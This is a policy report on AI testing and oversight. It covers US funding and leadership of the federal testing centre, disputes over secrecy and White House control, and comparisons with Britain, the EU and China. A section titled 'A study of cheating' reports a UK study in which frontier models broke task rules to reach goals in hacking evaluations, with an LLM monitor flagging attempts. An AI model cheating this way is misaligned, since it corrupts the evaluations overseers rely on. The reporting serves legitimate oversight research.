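NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI after deployment. For this document, NIST held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research literature to find out how organisations monitor AI now and what makes it difficult.

Testing is difficult partly because the product can change afterward. Grok made antisemitic posts in 2025 after someone apparently added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. A test from the week before would not have covered that instruction.

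A test result can also mislead when the product stays the same. Suppose an AI system catches 90% of fraudulent loans and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An agency tests it on 1,000 old loans, of which 100 are fraudulent. The system flags 90 fraudulent loans and 45 honest ones, so two thirds of its flags are right. But if only 10 in every 1,000 new applications are fraudulent, a system with the same error rates will flag 9 of those and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags will be right.

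OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for changes in the system, its data and how people use it. GSA also requires staff to re-register each use every year. But across the government, agencies reported having monitoring in place for only 40 of the 445 high-impact uses.

### Faster adoption or more paperwork?

Federal agencies are using more AI. The number of uses they reported rose by 69% in 2025, though part of the rise comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects. Without NASA, the increase was about 50%. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

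Testing probably did little to speed or slow that growth. Only 12% of the reported uses are high-impact, so the testing rules didn't apply to most of them, and the growth came before the April 2026 deadline. Many projects are not yet in operation, and some may have stalled. The inventory lists 1,040 uses in operation, 1,479 that agencies are still preparing, and 440 pilots. Brookings attributes slow adoption to a shortage of skilled staff, a cautious culture, problems with purchasing and funding, and low public trust.

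Good tests might help a cautious manager approve an AI system, but they require skilled people that agencies lack. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but in October an Agriculture Department official said that staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

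In December 2025, OMB told agencies to write "unbiased AI principles" into their vendor contracts for language models by March 2026 (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). GSA then drafted a standard clause, and Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to it, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

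The final version, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October 2026, is milder. Vendors must still hand over documents and testing methods on request, and the government may evaluate their models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. A company can't prepare for a test if nobody can say what counts as failing. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

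The blank entries in the inventory suggest a shortage of recorded test results rather than too much testing. OMB tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, which is probably the quickest way for testing to speed up adoption. For example, the VA reported a tool that summarises clinical data, according to GovExec (2026). If it published how often that tool makes mistakes, a military hospital could start from those results. When an agency tests a product and records nothing, the next agency has to pay for the same test again.

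## Does the US testing centre have the money, independence and openness it needs?

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, and up to $10 million for the testing centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both figures from the statement that accompanied the spending law. The $10 million is almost certainly part of the $55 million, because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts all of the agency's AI work in 2026 at $56 million. So the Associated Press was right to report, in a November story published by ABC News, that the centre gets $10 million a year. The rest of the $55 million pays for other AI work at NIST.

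Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a third figure, about $15 million for 2026. That includes $5 million from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their computer systems. Because the loan is temporary, the remaining $10 million or so is a better guide to what the centre can count on.

The centre's exact headcount is harder to establish. NIST's budget table has one line for all AI work, with 93 positions and the equivalent of 82 full-time staff. The budget on that line comes to about $680,000 per person, including equipment and outside contracts. At that rate, $10 million would support about 15 people and $15 million about 22, though the centre may spend its money quite differently. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff.

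Running benchmarks is probably not the main expense. At the $12.50 per task that UK AISI paid to run Opus 4.5, 285 hacking puzzles would cost about $3,600, although harder tasks and failed attempts cost more. The centre mostly needs people who can build private tasks, read logs and attack safeguards, and who could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. Uplift studies are also expensive. A study with 600 participants would require $240,000 in pay, or 2.4% of the centre's yearly allocation, and produce a result about one model.

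The administration and a House committee have both proposed more money. For 2027, NIST asked for $73 million and 34 more positions for AI, the only programme for which it sought an increase. But it also proposed cutting $20 million from biotechnology and $4.5 million from cybersecurity, two subjects in which the centre tests models. The House Appropriations Committee's bill (2026) would allow the centre up to $15 million, some of which must pay for grants to make AI chips more secure and verify their location. The bill passed the committee on a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026), and still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

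Transformer reported in July that a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million for the centre, the most that House rules allowed. An earlier discussion draft proposed $100 million. Authorising a sum only permits Congress to provide it later. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, perhaps because a larger staff could finish its tests sooner.

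### Changes of director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but Burns lasted only four days. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) cited a Commerce official who said the department had decided to go in another direction. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in, partly out of dislike for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, but only the second explains why the department would change its mind so quickly.

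The next director, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk. He resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason (Quartz, 2026), though one of its officials told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary.

Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director of the centre. The department said it would name a permanent director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, ABC News reported that the centre still didn't have one. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which has about 2,700 positions.

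### Who controls the centre?

The centre is independent only by custom, though ABC News calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. It is part of NIST, whose director answers to the commerce secretary, and no statute defines its duties. The secretary can therefore rewrite them, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

Much of what is known about the dispute over control in 2026 rests on unnamed officials:

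| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About April | Lutnick invites two White House officials to help manage the centre | An unnamed Commerce official |
| May | The Commerce Department removes details of new testing agreements from its website | Reported by Transformer |
| Early June | Administration officials tell the centre to pause its public reports on models | Unnamed sources |
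| 20 July | Fall resigns and Raman takes over | Commerce Department spokespeople |
| 12 October | News of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | News that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

The April and October entries come from The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three people due to move would report to the two White House officials, Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser) and Sean Cairncross (the national cyber director). Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The White House later declined to answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

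These accounts are more credible together than separately, because they come from people in different positions (a current White House official, a senior Commerce official and two former officials) and all describe control moving towards the White House. The October and November stories may describe the same arrangement. The centre still formally belongs to NIST, which published its draft guide to uplift studies in late November, but the White House most likely now has a large say in how the centre is run. This last point is an inference from anonymous sources.

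Other officials have since joined the chain of command. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI.

Members of Congress from both parties had already begun asking questions. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios, in a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), to let the centre continue its work and publish its research where possible. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked about a broader subject than the centre's reports, the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They addressed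 their letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, to six senior officials at three departments and the White House, which suggests that it wasn't clear who was in charge.

Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna asked him to explain, by 1 September, the changes of director, the missing web page and the halt in reports. Khanna cited public reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but the Commerce Department has confirmed only that Fall resigned.

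### What did the centre stop publishing?

The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that was wrong. The centre's list of publications on NIST's website includes three assessments of Chinese models from between July and September, and the centre has since added guidance on accidents and the draft on uplift. The statement is closer to the truth for American models:

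| Type of publication | Before June 2026 | From June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on American models | Last one in December 2024 | None |
| Reports on Chinese models | September and December 2025, May 2026 | Two in July, one in September |
| Results on Chinese censorship | September and December 2025 | None by mid-August, according to Khanna |
| Guidance and testing methods | Several | Incident guidance and a draft on uplift studies |

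The centre resumed publishing reports on Chinese models within eight weeks of the reported June order to pause. No public information shows whether officials lifted the order for those models or never meant it to cover them.

The White House's order to stop publishing model evaluations changed less for American models than it seemed to, because the centre had not published a report on an American model for 18 months. By the time of the order, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only about five reports on particular models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) incorrectly describes all of the more than 40 evaluations as public. The order may still have stopped reports that the centre was about to release. Two people told Transformer that testing continued.

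The centre published the censorship results that the AI Action Plan called for when it tested Chinese models in 2025, but not when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, so the omissions probably began before the June order. There's an innocent explanation for the lack of censorship results for Kimi K3, since British and American testers had only a short time before Moonshot released the weights and looked only at hacking. That doesn't explain why the longer report on GLM-5.2 also left them out.

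### Should the results be secret?

Secrecy is easiest to defend before a developer has fixed a flaw or released the model, when a report could help attackers or competitors. Companies also hand over their models voluntarily, and they might stop if they didn't trust the centre to keep what it learns confidential. The NSA also has a reason to classify its benchmark, since a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold.

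The centre's practice doesn't fit these reasons well. It publishes its findings on Chinese open-weight models, although nobody can fix a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded. It says almost nothing about American closed models, whose developers can sometimes fix a flaw for every user within a day. I think it's fair to publish the Chinese results, because attackers can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, so they learn little from a report that they couldn't find out anyway. But that doesn't justify silence about an American model months after its release.

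Some developers accept disclosure. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several flaws that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. OpenAI also publicly described the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, after fixing them.

Secrecy limits what buyers can learn from the centre and what outsiders can check. An American bank choosing between two American models can learn about them from the centre only when they appear as comparisons in a report on a Chinese model. When CAISI released its scores for GLM-5.2, readers could compare some of them with Z.ai's own figures and see that they matched. Nobody outside the government and the companies can check the unpublished evaluations this way, or find out whether a developer fixed the problems the testers found.

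The effect may be worse abroad, where buyers already have reason to doubt the findings of an agency that promotes American AI. When all its recent assessments are of Chinese models, even correct scores look like marketing. The government would probably earn more trust in other countries by publishing some unflattering results about American models than by publishing another report on DeepSeek.

Budd also made a competitive argument for openness, saying that published findings help researchers and the companies that build benchmarks, and warn American businesses away from insecure Chinese models. But Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible", and supported the NSA's part in the testing. The centre could, for example, wait until a developer has fixed a flaw, then report what it tested, how the model did and whether the fix worked, without giving details of the attack.

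### Would being closer to the White House help?

The best argument for moving the centre's leaders is how little influence they had in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. The centre seems to have tested the model only days before the withdrawal, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

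Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar situation. Wiles had not usually dealt with AI policy day-to-day, but was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was reportedly carrying on Sacks's work, and Cairncross had clashed with Bessent. Someone who had run the tests might have told these officials how much extra ability the disputed technique gave an attacker. A White House official gave much the same reason for the October plan, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made.

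Supporters also told the Associated Press that the centre might get more money. This argument is less convincing, because Congress controls the centre's budget, and the proposals to increase it in 2027 came while the Commerce Department was still clearly in charge.

The main risk is political pressure on the findings. Critics worry that officials could alter or play down results to please the technology industry. Pressure could also harm a particular company. The administration has quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models, and if the reported reason for Burns's removal is right, hostility to the company has already affected who may run the centre. If the centre gave an Anthropic model a bad result and a competitor's model a good one, outsiders couldn't tell whether the difference came from the models or from the quarrel, especially if the centre published neither test.

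Developers' agreements with the centre are voluntary, so a company that expected unfair treatment could withdraw or hand over less. In May, when the centre announced three new agreements, Fall called "independent, vigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to the Miami Herald. That independence and rigour also make testing worthwhile for the companies that submit to it.

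The White House could use the centre's expertise without managing the people who do the tests. Staff could send urgent findings to Kratsios and Cairncross the same day, while the director of NIST decided how to test and what to publish. The reported plan would have three of the centre's senior officials answer to the White House. It would also take them out of a small organisation that already lacks a full-time director.

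Congress could give the centre some protection by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's duties into law and make it harder for an administration to abolish or quietly repurpose it. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the energy, state or defence departments, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with a tester's duty to report problems. None of these changes would stop a president's staff from pressuring the centre's director. Publishing results would do more to counter that pressure, since a finding is harder to soften when outsiders can see the method and rerun part of the test.

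### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the system Trump created in June. It objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also objects that companies have no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

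To address the first problem, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre at MITRE. They would assess models, but officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement to approve cloud services for federal agencies.

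These assessors would have no financial stake in the result, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and is already a major customer. An assessor could still usefully tell the NSA that its benchmark was measuring the wrong thing. But if the assessment stayed classified, it would be of little use to a buyer or a foreign government.

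The federation accepts that an extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have the staff, secure buildings and defence contracts they would need. How much the step delays a release depends on when the centres do the work. Suppose the NSA needs 10 days to decide whether a model is covered, and an assessor needs another 10 to check. If the checks come one after the other, and the government then uses its full 30 days, a developer has to hand over the model 50 days before its trusted partners get it, instead of 40. If the assessor works during the 30 days, the check adds no delay.

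The assessors could also review the benchmark once or twice a year instead of checking every model. That wouldn't delay any release, but it would miss mistakes about particular models. For a system whose rules outsiders can't read, I'd start with these reviews and check individual models only when a developer disputes a decision.

The second proposal would cost less. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small power company could see whether it qualified, even if it wasn't already a customer of a frontier developer. Publishing the criteria wouldn't reveal who the partners are or what is in the classified benchmark, and it wouldn't delay any models.

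## How do other countries' testing programmes compare?

Britain spends far more than the United States on its main testing body, but neither country can make a developer hand over a frontier model. The European Union has had that power since August 2026. In China, companies must test public AI services themselves and register them before launch.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
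|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to make developers take part | None | None | Yes, with fines | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| Yearly budget | About $10 million for the testing centre | £66 million for the AI Security Institute | No separate total for testing | Spread over several bodies |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Companies report on their own tests; officials can demand access | Companies test, then file the results with regulators |
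| What the public sees | Reports on Chinese models; methods | Studies that name models; trend reports; free software | Rules and guidance, while companies' reports stay confidential | Lists of registered services; some benchmark results |
| Stated economic purpose | Adoption and American dominance | Public trust, adoption and a testing industry | One set of rules for the single market | "Healthy development" of AI, alongside national security |

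### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI says it receives £66 million a year. That is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is consistent with ABC News's report that the American centre gets about one-eighth as much. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that were spread over three years, for example, the budget would rise to £106 million a year.

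The institute can therefore study a wider range of risks. Besides hacking and weapons, it looks at whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or evade human control. The American centre has been told to focus on "demonstrable" risks, which gives such subjects less weight.

But all of this depends on companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a statutory right to examine models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. In April 2026, a minister told Parliament that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions, and that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

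That gap mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

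The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. Britain therefore needs the company's consent to test a model and, in practice, Washington's too.

In early December, British Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing because acting alone might cut Britain off from foreign technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

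The government has nevertheless proposed new powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a 19 October amendment to a cybersecurity bill as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both descriptions could be accurate, since ministers would settle much of the detail later in secondary legislation.

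The AI Security Institute is more open than its American counterpart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an overview of two years of testing, and the institute publishes results on named American models. It also gives away Inspect, the testing package that CAISI used on GLM-5.2. But members of Parliament have found the institute hard to reach. In a September letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting.

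### A study of cheating

The AI Security Institute's July 2026 study of hacking exercises, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model tried to cheat without being prompted to, some more often than others. In each exercise, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers in a simulated computer system while staying within set limits. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules.

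Another language model read the full record of each run and marked any attempt. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that people had found. It can still miss cases, so the rates are minimums.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates from 475 runs of each model. The margins of error below come from the standard formula for a percentage.

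| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ±3.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ±3.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ±2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ±2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ±2.4 points |

GPT-5.4's rate is 67 runs out of 475, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The margins also assume that every run is independent, so the true margins are wider if the models attempted the same exercises repeatedly.

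The British researchers counted all attempts to cheat, while CAISI counted only those that succeeded, so these rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.1% to 4.8% that CAISI found in its own logs. People at the institute also read the records behind its published capability scores, and they know of no successful cheating in them. This checking takes time, so even failed cheating slows each evaluation.

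The study found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, which suggests that training methods matter more. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. These results may be more useful than another capability score to a company that wants an agent to work unsupervised.

### What does Britain gain without leading developers?

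The leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, so Britain can't justify its spending on testing as help for national champions. Its clearest gain from testing is advice that reaches the top of government. On 29 November 2026 the institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

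Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He proposed four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, including independent checks by experts who might work inside AI companies. The American centre seems to have had much less influence when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

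The British government also hopes the country can sell AI testing as a service. The industry uses the term "assurance" for services that check whether AI is safe and reliable. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) forecast a world market of $276 billion by 2030, but it also counted security, authentication and risk management. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British industry provides 12,500 jobs and is worth more than £1 billion a year, and they cite a government estimate of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

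That estimate deserves scepticism. Going from £1 billion to £20 billion in five years would take growth of about 80% a year. The institute also can't claim credit for all the industry's existing jobs, because some of the organisations, such as Faculty AI, are older than it is.

Wider use of AI could be worth much more. The parliamentary committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year. If testing raised that gain by 0.2%, the increase would more than cover the institute's £66 million. A UK government press release in March 2025 also linked security research to public confidence, adoption and growth. Nobody appears to have measured whether people or companies use more AI because the institute exists.

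Expertise may attract investment too. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will apply AI to biological threats. The Treasury calls this a vote of confidence in British talent, but the companies may also want new customers.

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in 2024 to apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the Act, the office can evaluate a model if a company's documents don't show whether the company is following the rules, or to investigate a systemic risk, a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

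A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's main rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, with a later date for AI built into regulated products. They did not change the date for general-purpose models.

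The EU requires developers of the largest models to run their own evaluations, including red teaming, and to report serious incidents, but they don't need a licence to release a model. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. The EU's requirements also apply to the largest open-weight models, including Chinese ones on the EU market, whereas the White House's framework exempts open models.

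The AI Office has more legal power than UK AISI but much less testing experience. In 2025 it sought outside help with technical work on AI safety, through contracts worth about €9 million in total. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge them.

### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The companies do much of the testing themselves or hire a laboratory to do it. Officials then review the results and can also test the service.

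The national standard for these assessments is unusually specific. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and 500 harmless ones, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. The limit on refusing harmless questions keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

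The risks include discrimination and violations of "core socialist values", so the assessment enforces censorship as well as safety. It applies to services offered to the public in China, but not to purely internal use.

State-backed bodies do further testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory studies the risks of frontier models. In November 2026 the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If those standards apply to training and internal use, they would cover risks that registration at launch does not.

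### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

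Britain and the United States, the network's two leading members, describe its purpose differently. British ministers talk about trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI aims to spread technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

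They have still agreed on methods. The network published a list of shared practices and open questions in February 2026, then its first full guide in July. The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2 and covers similar topics, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It adds advice for outside testers on elicitation, which means improving the prompts and tools until the model performs at its full ability.

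Some members published their own papers. The Canadian institute argued that testers should be open about their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about weapons. The French institute advised testers with little money to start by asking what decision the results could change. Singapore's institute looked at testing a complete product instead of the model alone. The network plans to work on agents next.

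### Does whoever writes the tests shape the market?

Testing methods spread between countries, so a country that publishes a usable method early can expect others to build on it. Institutes in several countries use Britain's Inspect, and NIST says the network's early consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated benchmarks.

There is much less evidence that this helps the country's companies sell more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that British firms would gain a distinct advantage if Inspect became the industry standard, because they could hire people trained on it and work with its developers. But they give no sales figures, and an American or French firm can download the same software free. NIST's face recognition tests are evidence against such an advantage, since Chinese and Russian companies won prizes in an American contest.

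A test affects a market far more if companies must pass it to sell their products. China's assessment determines which chatbots the public can use, and a large government buyer could have a similar effect by requiring a test in its contracts. The claim is therefore convincing for compulsory tests but still mostly unproven for voluntary ones.

### Do different national tests burden exporters?

Differing rules reduce trade in other industries. Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (2015), in *Product standards and margins of trade*, studied French exporters facing restrictive food and health standards abroad. Fewer companies exported to countries with those standards, and those that still did sold less there. The effect was smaller for large companies.

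The same pattern is likely in AI, because much of the cost of preparing for a test is fixed. Suppose each country's test costs a developer $200,000 in staff time. Four tests would then cost $800,000, which would be negligible for OpenAI but 8% of revenue for a start-up earning $10 million.

The sharpest conflict is over political content. A chatbot that follows the party line does well in China's assessment and badly in CAISI's censorship tests. A Chinese exporter may therefore need its chatbot to behave differently in different markets. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English. Foreign companies face the reverse problem when they sell in China. Apple chose Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold there, although OpenAI's decision not to offer its services in China also limited Apple's options.

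There is little evidence that the other programmes have done harm. Britain's tests are voluntary, and a company that declines can still sell its model there. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024, but the AI Act's rules for such models did not yet apply, and the dispute was largely about personal data.

Delays could become a bigger burden if governments insist on testing one after another, as the White House did in September. If each of the network's ten members took 14 days, a developer would wait 140 days for consecutive tests but only 14 for simultaneous ones. The network's guide should make results easier to compare, though it doesn't require members to accept each other's tests. British and American testers have already shown with Kimi K3 that one joint evaluation can serve two governments.

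## Should testing before release be required by law?

The European Union can force a developer to hand over a model, while the White House has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control under the accord, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

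1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including in hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

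An auditor could meet the third requirement without testing a model, because the accord requires the auditor to check only whether the company's controls work. The auditor also reports to the company's board. The accord doesn't specify who would check that a company had kept its promises, or what would happen if it hadn't.

Trump called the voluntary safety accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also said he might set up a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

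*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. One of the promises now has a deadline, but a company could meet it and still show its auditor very little.

The accord also doesn't cover all the same companies as the early-access agreements. Meta signed the accord but was not among the five developers that had agreed by May to give the testing centre early access to their models. Microsoft had agreed to give early access but didn't sign the accord.

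### What the bills would do

Several bills would replace these promises with legal duties. Most rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to assess developers. None of the bills had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | What triggers it | Can the government block a release? | Timing | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
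| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Energy Department | Training with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part | Programme starts within 90 days | No override |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Licensed private verifiers | Developer's size | No agency veto, but an attorney general could ask a court | Verifiers report at least twice a year | Overrides laws on developing models |
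| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, since revised) | Licensed private verifiers | Developer's size, in the July text | Yes | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days, in the July text | July text overrode new state rules on audits and reporting; revised bill leaves stronger laws alone |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, December 2026) | Private verifiers | Planned release of an advanced model | Yes, every release needs approval | Release waits for approval | Leaves stronger laws alone |
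| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators inside companies | Use inside the company or release | Yes | Emergency powers almost at once, most other duties after 18 months | Leaves stronger laws alone |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in testing, but it wouldn't make deployment depend on doing well in the tests. A developer that refused to take part couldn't deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

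The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced, sorts developers into three tiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets these duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it. It also has to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
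- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, also has to publish its safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, also has to hire a licensed verifier, which reports to the government at least every six months.

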